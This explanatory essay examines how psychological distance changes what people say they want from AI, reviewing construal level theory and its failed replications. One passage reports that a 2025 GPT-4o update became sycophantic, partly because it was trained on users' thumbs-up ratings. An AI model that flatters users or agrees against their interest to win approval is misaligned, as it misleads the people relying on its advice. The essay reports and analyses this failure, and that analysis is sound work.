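# How psychological distance changes what people say they want from AI systems

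## The ways people are asked what they want from AI

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people want an AI system to do or value. It is part of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, and today it mostly concerns chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Pollsters and developers sometimes ask in general terms about AI as a whole, decades from now. At other times they show someone two replies and ask which is better. These questions differ in psychological distance, which is how far something seems from oneself, here and now. People may answer them differently even when the underlying issue is the same.

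### One question asked five ways

Should an AI tell people unwelcome truths? A researcher could put that question in at least five ways:

- In thirty years, should the AI that society relies on tell people truths they do not want to hear?
- Should today's AI assistants do that?
- A stranger shows an assistant a plan to open a café, and the plan is bad. Should the assistant tell the stranger so?
- You have put your savings into a plan to open a café, and tonight you will show it to an assistant. If the plan is bad, should the assistant tell you?
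- Here are two replies to the plan you have just sent. One points out that the rent would eat more than half the takings. The other praises your vision and wishes you luck. Which do you prefer?

Someone could answer yes to all four questions about whether AI should be honest and then pick the flattering reply. The question about society in thirty years brings to mind public matters, such as propaganda and trust, and saying yes has no consequences for the respondent. The question about tonight makes them think about their savings and how bad news would feel. When they compare two replies on a screen, they may not notice that honesty is at issue, because the frank reply may also be longer, colder or wrong about rents in that street. But closeness doesn't necessarily favour flattery. A person with savings at risk has the most reason to want the truth, and might prefer the assistant to be gentler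 with a stranger.

The first two questions differ in date and also in the kind of system they describe. The AI of thirty years from now may advise governments or run businesses, while today's assistant comments on a café. A viewpoint effect is a difference in answers caused by how distant the same system seems. A system effect is a difference in answers caused by asking about different systems, such as more powerful or more autonomous ones.

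Developers have to care about this because some of these answers end up in their written principles and others in their training data. OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how its models should behave. They should be truthful by default, and only explicit instructions can override this, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Their politeness must stop short of white lies that amount to sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that works against the user's interest. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The company began to withdraw the update three days later.

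OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company had newly added to its training signals. These ratings sometimes favour more agreeable responses, and OpenAI thinks they likely amplified the shift towards sycophancy. The company launched the model because a trial with a small number of users had gone well, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment in which several changes combined, and psychological distance may not be the reason, because rating a reply differs from writing a principle in many other ways. Still, OpenAI's principles already covered in general terms how a model should handle unwelcome truths, and the company released a model that broke those principles, probably in part because of how users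 rated individual replies.

### Distance, wording and kinds of preference

Construal level theory, a psychological theory of how distance changes judgment, describes four dimensions of psychological distance. Distance in time separates tonight from a day thirty years from now. Distance in space separates an assistant on one's own phone from one in a hospital on another continent. Social distance runs from oneself through friends to strangers and society at large. The fourth is likelihood, which researchers often call hypotheticality. A reply that one has to imagine is more distant than one that exists.

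A question can be near on one dimension of psychological distance and far on another. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that Anthropic asked Claude users in a large interview project, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The question is socially close because it concerns the respondent's own life, but the magic wand makes it extremely hypothetical.

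A question has general wording if it is about a principle or an attribute in itself, and case wording if it is about one described situation or response. Either wording can be used for a near or distant subject, such as a general question about this evening's assistant or a case question about a robot nurse in 2056. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) quotes a very general example from the PRISM survey, which invited people to imagine setting core principles for a model to follow "no matter what task you ask it to perform".

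*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote to shape its model's character, discusses honesty both in general terms and through a specific case. In general, it says Claude should be honest with people "even if it's not what they want to hear". In the case, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude should not deceive the owner, but it could point out that hindsight brings a clarity nobody had at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. The principle still applies, but the case raises issues of grief, tact and emphasis that don't come up when people are asked only whether AI should be honest. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own document, where "be honest" counts as a good value but "not a complete decision procedure".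 *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares steering AI models with the work of judges, who reason from statutes and earlier cases together.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, and a revealed preference is what their choices or ratings imply they want. The first four café questions collect stated preferences, and the choice between two replies collects a revealed one. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) gathered both from the same people. Participants first ranked four replies to a user's request. They then rated six criteria that a hypothetical reply might meet, each on a scale from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this).

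### The main forms of value elicitation

Opinion surveys ask a sample of the public mostly general questions. In the *Anthropic Public Record*, Anthropic (2026) asked 51,993 Americans to pick their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17 and to flag which of 20 possible harms worried them. It also asked how much AI involvement they would like in their own jobs. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked about topics ranging from AI in people's daily lives to the threat that future AI might pose to human survival. There is no fixed process for using survey answers to shape a model. Anthropic presents its results alongside its policy proposals and describes no step that would turn them into training data, so the results have an effect only to the extent that executives and lawmakers act on them.

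The public can influence a model more directly by contributing to its constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train or steer the model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method in which members of the public contribute through Polis, an online platform for deliberation. Researchers turn the contributions into principles, and further training teaches a model to follow them. Anthropic has Claude use the company's constitution to write practice conversations and rank possible responses, so a few general sentences can shape a great many training examples.

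The public can also influence written principles without ever seeing them. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people ranked four replies to each of a set of prepared requests, and the researchers turned disagreements with the Model Spec into proposed amendments. Turning judgments about specific cases into general principles is easy to get wrong, and OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

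Custom instructions let a user tell an assistant how to respond, for instance in what tone. They apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). The model receives them as text alongside the user's requests, so they normally affect only that user. However, OpenAI announced when it launched the feature that it might also use them to improve its models, after taking steps to remove personal identifiers. Someone who writes "always be blunt with me" has answered the unwelcome-truth question in general terms, but the answer is about how they themselves want to be treated from now on.

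In training on human feedback, developers use people's rankings and ratings of responses to adjust a model so that it produces the kind of responses people rate highly. In the standard version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same request. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of response people tended to choose. The assistant then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

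A ranking puts responses in order, whereas a rating gives each response a score. Developers commonly train on rankings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that even when early projects let people mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, the developers kept only which response was preferred for training. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such a comparison does not record why people chose as they did or how strongly they felt, and does not let them separate what they personally like from what they think is good for the public. If a rater picks the frank reply to the café plan, the reward model is trained on that choice, which does not show whether the rater values honesty or just liked the shorter text.

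Records of use come from people using an assistant for their own purposes. They include thumbs-up clicks, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns such as how often people use the product. Developers can train models on these records, as OpenAI did with the thumbs data, or use them to decide whether to release a model, by giving a candidate to a small share of users and comparing the results. Anthropic's *Inviting hard questions* (2026) lists the study of anonymized usage data, along with surveys, interviews and focus groups, among the company's ways of understanding the public.

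The five forms usually sit at the following distances, though single questions stray from them, as the one about people's own jobs does.

| Form | Time | Space | Social closeness | Likelihood | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion surveys | Today to decades ahead | A country or the world | Mostly people in general | Mostly imagined | General |
| Public input to a constitution | The next model or so | Wherever people use the model | All users | Real model, imagined behaviour | Mostly general |
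| Custom instructions | From the next conversation | The user's own device | Oneself | Real assistant, tasks still unknown | General |
| Rankings and ratings | Now | The rater's screen | Often an invented user | Actual replies, often to invented requests | Case |
| Records of use | Now | The user's screen | Oneself | Actual replies to real requests | Case |

Opinion surveys and records of use differ on every dimension of distance, and surveys measure stated preferences while records of use measure revealed ones. If people tell pollsters they want frank AI but then click on flattery, we can't tell from that gap alone which difference caused it. Custom instructions are a useful comparison because they are worded generally but are close to the user on most dimensions. Written principles can also be closer in time than they look, since OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour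 no more than about three months ahead.

### How researchers express the size of a difference

To isolate one kind of distance, an experimenter can give two groups the same question with only that distance changed and compare the average answers. Researchers often report the result as an effect size d, the difference between the two group averages in units of standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

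d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate from 1 to 7 how important it is for AI to tell unwelcome truths. One group thinks about AI in thirty years and averages 5.6, while the other thinks about their own assistants tonight and averages 5.0. If the standard deviation in both groups is 1.5, the effect size is d = (5.6 − 5.0) / 1.5 = 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The two groups' ratings would still overlap heavily. If they follow a bell curve, a random member of the thirty-years group would give a higher rating than a random member of the tonight group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

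A small d can still matter when opinion is almost evenly split. If 52% of raters prefer the frank reply about the café plan to the flattering one, and a change in the question shifts every rater's preference towards the flattering reply by 0.1 standard deviations, the share preferring the frank reply drops to 48% on the same bell-curve assumption. A reward model that fits those comparisons would then score the flattering reply higher.

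## Construal level theory and what it predicts

Construal level theory is the best-known explanation of why people might judge the same thing differently when it seems further away. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced it in 1998 for distance in time, and researchers later extended it to space, social closeness and likelihood. The theory claims that distance makes people represent a thing more abstractly, and that the more abstract representation changes how they evaluate it and what they choose. Hundreds of experiments seemed to support the theory, but much larger replications have since found little sign that distance makes people's representations more abstract. Either claim could be true without the other, so it matters which one a prediction about AI depends on.

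### From distance to abstraction

Construal level is how abstractly a person represents something. A scientist can think of an afternoon's work as advancing science, which is a high-level construal, or as typing in the morning's measurements, a low-level one. High-level construals keep the purpose and main features of a thing and drop the setting and details. *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003) distinguishes high-level features, which alter the meaning of the whole event when they change, from low-level features, which barely affect it. A plan to open a café becomes a different plan if the café turns into a bookshop, but not if the opening moves from Monday to Tuesday.

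Abstract features change less than concrete ones from one time, place or person to another, so they are more useful for thinking or talking about distant situations. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a request to "play some music", which makes sense almost anywhere, while a request to "play a CD" only works where people have CDs.

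Trope and Liberman also explain how people might acquire the habit of thinking abstractly about distant events, though they call this account speculative. The details of a future event usually become clear only as it approaches, and people can often put off deciding until then. So they start with the general purpose, fill in the details later, and come to associate distance with abstraction. Trope and Liberman think people then apply this habit too widely, and keep thinking abstractly about a distant event even when they have all the details and must decide now.

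Without that last step, the theory would amount to little more than the claim that people know less about the far future. That step also means that a fair test has to give people the same information about the near and the distant event. Most questions about AI in thirty years don't do this, because nobody knows what such a system will cost or how people will talk to it. People may leave those details out of their answers because they don't know them.

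Researchers usually measure construal level with the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that Vallacher and Wegner published in 1989. It lists 25 everyday activities and offers two descriptions of each, one about the means and one about the purpose. For "locking a door", the choice is between "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". A person's score is the number of purpose descriptions they choose.

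In the first study of their 1998 paper, Liberman and Trope asked 32 participants to imagine doing 19 of the activities either "tomorrow" or "next year". Those who imagined next year chose more of the purpose descriptions. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, calculate an effect size of d = 0.92 from the published statistics. If that were the true effect, a random person from the next-year group would choose more purpose descriptions than a random person from the tomorrow group about 74% of the time. But with so few participants, the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effect sizes that fit the data, runs from 0.18 to 1.66.

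In another part of the same study, people described seven activities, such as reading a science fiction book, in their own words. "Broadening my horizons" counted as high-level, because people broaden their horizons by reading, and "flipping pages" counted as low-level, because they read by flipping pages. High-level descriptions were again more common for activities imagined as happening next year.

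In 2006, Fujita and colleagues ran the equivalent experiment for spatial distance. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved into a new apartment, either just outside the city and under 3 miles away, or just outside Los Angeles and over 3,000 miles away. The students then chose descriptions for 13 activities from the form. Those with the distant apartment chose more purpose descriptions (d = 0.55, confidence interval 0.06 to 1.03). According to the published article, the students imagined helping a friend move, but Calderon and colleagues obtained the original materials, in which the students themselves had moved. This makes the result a little harder to interpret, because moving across a continent changes a person's life more than moving 3 miles, so the two groups' scenarios differed in more than distance.

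Other early evidence doesn't use the form. In *The effect of temporal distance on level of mental construal*, Liberman, Sagristano and Trope (2002) had 84 students sort 38 objects into groups for each of four occasions, such as a camping trip or a yard sale. The occasions were either a few days or many months away. Students who imagined the later date made fewer and therefore broader groups, averaging 5.90 against 7.06 (d of roughly 0.8). For one of the four occasions, moving house, the difference was small enough to be chance. Liberman and colleagues could cite only one earlier study that had measured the first link directly, the 1998 study. Most of the other early experiments recorded what people chose.

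### From abstraction to choice

According to the second link, people who represent something abstractly give more weight to the value of its main features and less to the value of its details. Trope and Liberman put this in words, but a weighted average is a simple way to write it:

attractiveness = w × H + (1 − w) × L

H is how good the thing seems when described abstractly, L is how good it seems when described in detail, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with construal level. If the first link holds, w also rises with distance.

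One example from the literature on construal level theory is giving a dollar to a homeless person on the New York subway late at night. Described abstractly, this is helping someone. Suppose that someone rates helping at 8 out of 10 and the late-night encounter at 3. If the abstract description has a weight of 0.7 for a distant occasion, the attractiveness is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If its weight is 0.3 for tonight, the attractiveness is 4.5. Distance should make other acts look worse. "Cheating", for example, sounds worse than peeking at a neighbour's exam. The theory therefore doesn't imply that people are generally optimistic about the future. In one experiment, people expected a good day a year away to be better than a good day tomorrow, and a bad day a year away to be worse than a bad day tomorrow.

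The theory's best-known application is to desirability, the value of an end, and feasibility, the ease of the means. For a job, these are how much someone would like to have it and how much time and effort it takes to get. Trope and Liberman class desirability as high-level because it concerns why someone acts, and feasibility as low-level because it concerns how. They support this with a study of lotteries, in which people cared about the prize whatever the odds were, but cared much less about the odds when the prize was small. If means matter mainly when the end is worth having, someone who considers only the essentials of a distant option will focus on its desirability.

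Liberman and Trope tested this in 1998 on students at Tel Aviv University who were choosing real course assignments. The topics were interesting or dull, and the reading was in Hebrew, the students' own language, or in English, which was harder for them. Each student chose one assignment to start immediately and another to start nine weeks later, with a week to complete each. They put ease ahead of interest for the immediate assignment and did the reverse for the later one. This is stronger evidence than choices about imagined activities, because the students had to do the work and had the same kind of information about both assignments. In another study in the paper, people planned 67.5 hours of activities for the coming week and 81.5 hours for a week a year away, apparently forgetting that the activities would compete for time.

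An experiment by Freitas, Salovey and Liberman is relevant to whether AI should tell unwelcome truths. People preferred informative but unflattering feedback about themselves for the distant future, and flattering feedback that told them little for the near future. The theory fits this result if learning about oneself counts as desirability and the discomfort of hearing criticism counts as feasibility. That classification is debatable, since feeling good about oneself could just as well be an end.

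Which features count as main ones also depends on the person's goal. Trope and Liberman showed this with student films that were either funny but uninformative or informative but not funny. Distance made the informative film relatively more attractive when the goal was to learn about a topic, and the funny film relatively more attractive when the goal was to get into a good mood. So we can't class honesty as high-level and warmth as low-level for every user, because warmth may be the main feature for someone who turns to an assistant for company.

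These experiments change the distance and record the choice, so they don't show that abstraction connects the two. To test whether abstraction itself affects choices, researchers have to change how abstractly people think while keeping the distance the same. *Manipulating the odds* describes how Rixom and Mishra did this for honesty. People led to think abstractly behaved more honestly than people led to think concretely, but less honestly when dishonesty would bring money to a charity. Abstract thinking seems to have strengthened whichever value the situation brought to mind. *Far Thoughts Fit Ideals*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, discusses a similar finding, in which judgments matched people's values better after a prompt to think abstractly. People who got no prompt answered like those who got a concrete one, which suggests that people normally think concretely.

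### Values as predictors of distant plans

Trope and Liberman expected general values, such as equality or independence, to guide plans for the distant future more than plans for the near future. For example, someone asked to give blood next year should decide mostly by what they think of blood donation, while the time and place should matter more if they are asked to do it tomorrow.

Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues (2009), in *When values matter*, tested this in four experiments. They measured people's values and had them read about eleven hypothetical situations, each with a behaviour that fitted one of the values. In the first two experiments, values predicted people's intentions better when the situation was in the distant future. In the third, values predicted intentions for the more distant situations, while feasibility predicted intentions for the closer ones. The fourth varied how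 abstractly people construed the behaviour. Values and intentions corresponded more closely when people construed the behaviour abstractly, and also when it was further off, so this experiment bears on the second link as well as the whole chain.

"Predicted better" refers to a correlation, which can change even when the average doesn't. Suppose that people are on average equally willing to recycle tomorrow and next year. Values would still predict next year's plans better if next year's volunteers were the people who care most about the environment and tomorrow's were the people who live next to a recycling bin. Eyal and colleagues' result therefore means that differences in people's values explain more of the differences in their plans when those plans are more distant, not that people become more principled at a distance.

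Eyal and colleagues' comparison of near and distant plans measured intentions, which people don't always carry out. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes an experiment in which just over 1,000 people wrote about a day in their future, either far ahead or only a few weeks away. According to Jonas Hjalmar Blom, a doctoral student in psychology at the university, those who had imagined the distant day then lived more in line with their values. This is a less direct test of the theory than Eyal and colleagues' study because it concerns how thinking about the future affects life in the present.

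### The state of the evidence in 2015

By 2015, Soderberg and colleagues had gathered 267 experiments for a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They analysed the first link separately from the effects of distance on evaluations, predictions and behaviour. They used Hedges' g, which is d with a correction for small samples.

| Effect of distance on | Studies | Average effect (g) | After adjusting for missing studies |
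|---|---|---|---|
| Construal level | 125 | 0.475 | 0.299 |
| Evaluations, predictions and behaviour | 179 | 0.526 | 0.383 |

The adjustment corrects for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish fewer studies that find no effect. It uses the lopsided spread of the results to estimate how many studies are missing, then fills them in. Here it added 39 for construal level and 59 for the other effects. Soderberg and colleagues preferred the unadjusted averages. They argued that imprecise measures make effects look smaller, which would roughly offset the bias, but granted that nobody could tell which distortion was bigger.

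The two averages don't fit together very well. If abstraction were the only way in which distance affected choices, then in a simple linear model

effect on choice = effect on abstraction × r

where r is the correlation between abstraction and choice among people at the same distance. Since r can't exceed 1, the effect on choice can't be larger than the effect on abstraction. With the unadjusted 0.475 and a fairly strong correlation of 0.5, it would be about 0.24, less than half of the 0.526 that Soderberg and colleagues found. The two averages come from largely different studies, and a crude measure of abstraction would make the first number too low. But distance may well affect choices in other ways too, for instance because people care less about rewards that arrive later.

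The limited range of the experiments also makes these results harder to apply to AI. Nearly all the studies of distance in time compared dates within a single year, whereas questions about future AI often reach decades ahead. Soderberg and colleagues found larger effects on construal level when the two dates were further apart, but that pattern may not hold beyond a year. Only four of the studies of evaluations, predictions and behaviour varied how likely or hypothetical something was, too few to calculate an average effect. Effects were also smaller in online studies, and pollsters now ask many questions about AI online.

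### What follows for questions about AI

None of the experiments above asked people about AI systems. The following predictions are derivations from the theory, not findings:

1. When people say in their own words what they want from AI, they will use more general terms for distant systems than for near ones. They might ask that the AI of thirty years from now treat people fairly, and that tonight's assistant stop opening every reply with a compliment. This needs only the first link.
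2. When people rate AI systems or choose between them, ends and principles such as fairness and honesty will weigh more for distant systems. Convenience, cost and side details such as the length of a reply will weigh more for near ones. An employer choosing between a fair but slow hiring tool and a quick but less fair one should lean further towards the fair one if it arrives in a year than if it arrives on Monday. This needs both links.
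3. People's general values will predict their answers about distant systems better than their answers about near ones. Someone's score on a questionnaire about honesty should correlate more strongly with their view of frank AI in thirty years than with their view of a frank assistant tonight. This also needs both links, and it needs people to see that the value is relevant to the question.
4. Getting people to think about why they use an assistant, before they judge its replies, will shift their judgments towards principles even if the assistant is in front of them. This needs only the second link, so it could be right even if distance has no effect on abstraction at all.

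Research on other behaviour gives the first prediction some indirect support. *Psychosocial Dimensions of Recycling in Small Island* cites a study in which people listed more beliefs about whether they could do something when it was in the near future, and more about whether it was worth doing when it was in the distant future. *Revisiting the self-interest versus values debate* makes an argument about public policy that resembles the third prediction: material self-interest should count for more in judgments about the near future, and values in judgments about the distant future. An illustrator's view of a rule on AI-generated images might then depend more on lost commissions if the rule starts next month, and more on beliefs about fairness if it starts in twenty years.

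All four predictions concern viewpoint effects, so they apply only when the system stays the same. If a survey found loftier answers about AI in 2056 than about today's chatbots, the result would fit the theory. It would also fit a system effect, since people may think powerful systems need principles more than weak ones do.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance which features count as ends and which as details. Low cost could be classed as a matter of feasibility, but it may be the main reason a family that can't afford a human tutor wants an AI one. If researchers classify cost only after seeing the answers, they can make almost any result fit the theory.

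The café plan provides an example of a risky prediction. Suppose the person's goal is a café that makes money. Frank criticism serves that goal and praise doesn't, so frankness is the main feature of a useful reply and the discomfort it causes is a side detail. The theory then implies that people will want frankness more from an assistant they will consult next year than from the same assistant tonight. Using the adjusted estimate for the first link and the same correlation of 0.5, the difference would be about 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 standard deviations. If 52% of people preferred the frank reply for next year, about 46% would prefer it tonight. The prediction is risky because someone about to sign a lease has an obvious reason to want the truth immediately, and it would be wrong if people wanted more frankness tonight than next year.

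## Whether the theory has held up in replication

The largest test of construal level theory so far gives little support to the theory's first claim, that psychological distance makes people think more abstractly. Calderon and colleagues ran four experiments in 78 laboratories, one for each dimension of psychological distance, and published the results in April 2026. Only distance in time had an effect in the predicted direction, and that effect was less than a tenth of the size of the original. Defenders of the theory blame the way the labs ran the experiments, but most replications of other experiments in this literature have had disappointing results too.

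### Four experiments in 78 laboratories

The project was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected data. This makes it hard to choose a convenient analysis after seeing the results. The researchers who ran the two original studies supplied their materials, and Nira Liberman, who co-founded the theory, advised on which kinds of measure to leave out.

Calderon and colleagues screened 106 earlier experiments for ones worth repeating that changed a single kind of distance and measured abstraction directly, instead of inferring it from people's choices. For time, they chose the first study in Liberman and Trope's 1998 paper. For space, the only suitable study was Fujita and colleagues' study about moving to a new apartment. They found no suitable study for social distance or likelihood, so they adapted the same two designs.

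All four experiments used the Behavior Identification Form, which pairs descriptions of an action's purpose with descriptions of how it is done. The team had pretested five measures by telling people to imagine events in more abstract or more concrete terms. Only scores on the form changed as expected.

The time experiment kept the original's 19 activities and two dates. In the space experiment, each lab used its own city and a distant one in the same country. For people in Gothenburg, the distant city was Kiruna, over 1,200 km away. The social experiment described someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, who is 26 and shares several of her interests, or about Paul, who is 44, had a very different education and shares none of them. In the likelihood experiment, a friend wants help moving house but will move only if he gets a new job, and he puts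 his chances of getting it at either 95% or 5%.

The 11,775 participants came from 27 countries and regions, with the largest groups in the United States and Germany. Their median age was 20 and 69% were women, so they resembled the usual student samples in psychology more than the general public. Nearly 3,000 people took part in each experiment, which gave each one an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.11.

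| Distance | Near and distant versions | Difference in how distant they felt (d) | Effect on abstraction (d, 95% interval) | Effect after adjusting for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
| Space | Own city or a distant one | 1.22 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person | 1.58 | −0.27 (−0.35 to −0.19) | 0.006 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
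| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance | 1.98 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |

A positive effect means people chose more purpose descriptions for the distant version, as the theory predicts. In the time experiment, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. A random person from the next-year group would choose more purpose descriptions than a random person from the tomorrow group about 52% of the time. In the 1998 study, the equivalent figure was 74%.

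The small average for time also combines opposite results for different activities. Responses shifted clearly towards the purpose description for five of the 19 activities when they were a year away, and clearly the other way for another five. A general tendency to think more abstractly about distant events should not produce that pattern.

The third column of the table comes from manipulation checks, which test whether the near and distant versions felt different to people. They felt very different. People said next year felt much further away than tomorrow, but this barely changed how they described locking a door.

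If the true effect is d = 0.08, the 1998 study was too small to measure it. With 32 participants, a difference has to reach about d = 0.72 to be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. A significant result would therefore overestimate the effect at least ninefold. Most of the other studies were also too small. The median experiment on distance and abstraction had 70 participants, which puts the threshold for significance at about 0.48. The average effect in Soderberg and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis was 0.475. The match may be partly a coincidence, but it is roughly what we would see if journals had mostly published results that were significant by chance.

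*Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, a 2022 post on the blog Replication Index, dismissed the theory before the labs had collected any data. The blogger said they knew nothing about the theory, but they distrusted published results in social psychology and had developed statistical methods for checking their credibility.

### Abstract answers that also sound nicer

In the social experiment, people described the more distant person's actions less abstractly, which seems to directly contradict the theory. The likely reason is a flaw in the questionnaire. Before the study began, a reviewer pointed out that its descriptions of purposes tend to sound nicer than its descriptions of means. "Securing the house", for instance, may sound better than "putting a key in the lock". Calderon and colleagues asked 302 people online to compare the two descriptions of each activity, and the participants rated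 the purpose descriptions as more positive (d = 0.75).

So people may have chosen purpose descriptions for Hannah because they wanted to describe her kindly. To check this, Calderon and colleagues estimated what the effect of social distance would be if both descriptions were equally pleasant. The estimate was 0.006, practically zero. The adjustment removed the result that contradicted the theory but did not produce the one the theory predicts.

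For distance in time, the same adjustment raised the estimate from 0.08 to 0.12, and the interval no longer included zero. This is the project's best evidence for the theory, but the effect is still well below what researchers usually call small.

The same flaw could easily turn up in questions about AI. "Treat everyone fairly" is more abstract than "ignore the applicant's postcode", but it also sounds nicer. If people preferred the first statement, a researcher could not tell whether they did so because it was more abstract or because it sounded nicer.

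### The defenders' objections

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, defends the theory and criticizes the replication. It objects that many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the study's language, and translations changed the meaning of the materials. It also argues that the near and distant versions were weak or confusing, or differed in pleasantness as well as distance. Calderon and colleagues' own data allow at least a partial test of most of these objections.

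Inattention was common. The researchers asked participants to pick out the distance they had read about from six options, and 17% got it wrong. In the time experiment, 21.5% did. Without these people, the estimate for time stays at 0.08, though its interval now just includes zero (−0.004 to 0.17). A single question won't catch everyone who was skimming. But if the true effect is 0.3, as in Soderberg and colleagues' adjusted estimate, and inattentive people show no effect, they would have to make up nearly three quarters of the sample to pull the average down to 0.08. A sample with that many inattentive people would probably not have reacted to Hannah and Paul as clearly as this one did.

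If poor translations had spoiled the experiments, the results should differ between languages. The labs used 15 languages, and Calderon and colleagues found no evidence that language or country affected any of the four results. Results also varied between labs no more than expected by chance. This test is limited because each lab had only about 37 people per experiment, and because comparing questionnaire languages reveals little about people who answered in a second language. Still, Calderon and colleagues calculate that the true effect of time in another similar lab would probably lie between −0.13 and 0.29. Even a lab with excellent translations would be unlikely to find an effect close to the original 0.92.

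The objection that the manipulations were too weak isn't very convincing for temporal distance, because the original study used almost the same words. If "tomorrow" and "next year" are too weak to change how abstractly people think, then the large effect found in 1998 needs another explanation.

The commentary also reasonably objects that the manipulation checks did not test the actual manipulations. Participants rated how distant "something taking place next year" felt, not how distant it felt to paint a room next year. They also rated a kind of distance used in a different experiment from their own. Calderon and colleagues did this so that the ratings would not depend on people's memory of their own instructions. The ratings show that the phrases differ in how distant they feel, but not that people kept the distance in mind through 19 activities. However, labs whose participants felt a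 bigger difference in distance did not get bigger effects on abstraction.

The objection is stronger for the experiments on social distance and likelihood. Calderon and colleagues designed these experiments themselves, although they took the manipulations from earlier studies. Someone who imagines measuring a room for carpeting in a friend's new home may soon forget that the friend has only a 5% chance of moving there. These two experiments are therefore weaker evidence against the theory than the two direct replications.

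The commentary's other evidence is a reanalysis of some of the project's data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of distance in time. Calderon and colleagues also found such an effect in the 78-lab project, so the disagreement is about its size and whether a better procedure would make it larger.

Calderon and colleagues cite 2023 work by Nguyen, Liberman and others suggesting that a modified version of the form gives larger and more reliable effects of time. The form also covers only one aspect of abstraction, the difference between why people do something and how they do it. The 78 labs did not repeat the task of sorting objects for a camping trip, so the finding that people form broader groups for distant occasions could still be right.

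The commentary also makes the theoretical argument that abstract features change less over distance. That explains why thinking abstractly about distant things would be useful, but it isn't evidence that people do so.

The second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, also discusses design and measurement but focuses more on how psychologists should judge theories in general. It recommends revising a theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure, and sharing research in forms that others can find and reuse. This is reasonable advice for psychologists, but someone writing a questionnaire about AI has to decide now whether to expect a difference. The best current estimate for distance in time is a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation.

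### Replications of other studies

Two studies before 2026 had already found weaker evidence for the theory than the original experiments had. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two experiments on likelihood, with 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34. They did not find that unlikely events made people think more abstractly. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood (2021) ran a large preregistered experiment on time. According to Calderon and colleagues, they found an effect in the expected direction, but it was much smaller than the original ones. Ledgerwood was also an author of the favourable 2015 meta-analysis, so hostility to the theory is unlikely to explain this result.

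Research on how people form impressions of others also found small effects. In *Psychological Distance and Impression Formation*, McCarthy reports a replication in which participants read a list of someone's traits that included either "warm" or "cold". Judging by the overall evidence, the choice between those words mattered only slightly more when the information was psychologically distant. Calderon and colleagues list the same work among the failed replications, which suggests the effect is close to zero.

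In 2024, Maier and colleagues cast doubt on the first link, the effect of distance on abstraction, by reanalysing the studies from Soderberg and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis. They combined several corrections for publication bias so that the result didn't depend on any single one. The corrected effect was close to zero, according to Calderon and colleagues, who describe the work as an unpublished preprint. Soderberg and colleagues' own correction had left it at 0.299.

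Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in this literature than studies of that size should produce. If every study has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, about half should miss it. When nearly all succeed, some failures have probably gone unpublished, or researchers have analysed their data in ways that turned negative results into positive ones. Corrections for bias always involve guesses about the missing studies, so this reanalysis would not be decisive alone. But the 78 labs published all their results and reached a similar result.

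*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented in June 2025 at a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, covers the theory more broadly than any of this work. Researchers randomly selected 20 published studies of the theory and repeated each with 2.5 times as many participants as the original, for a total of 6,513. Nineteen of the 20 failed to replicate. The average effect was below r = 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

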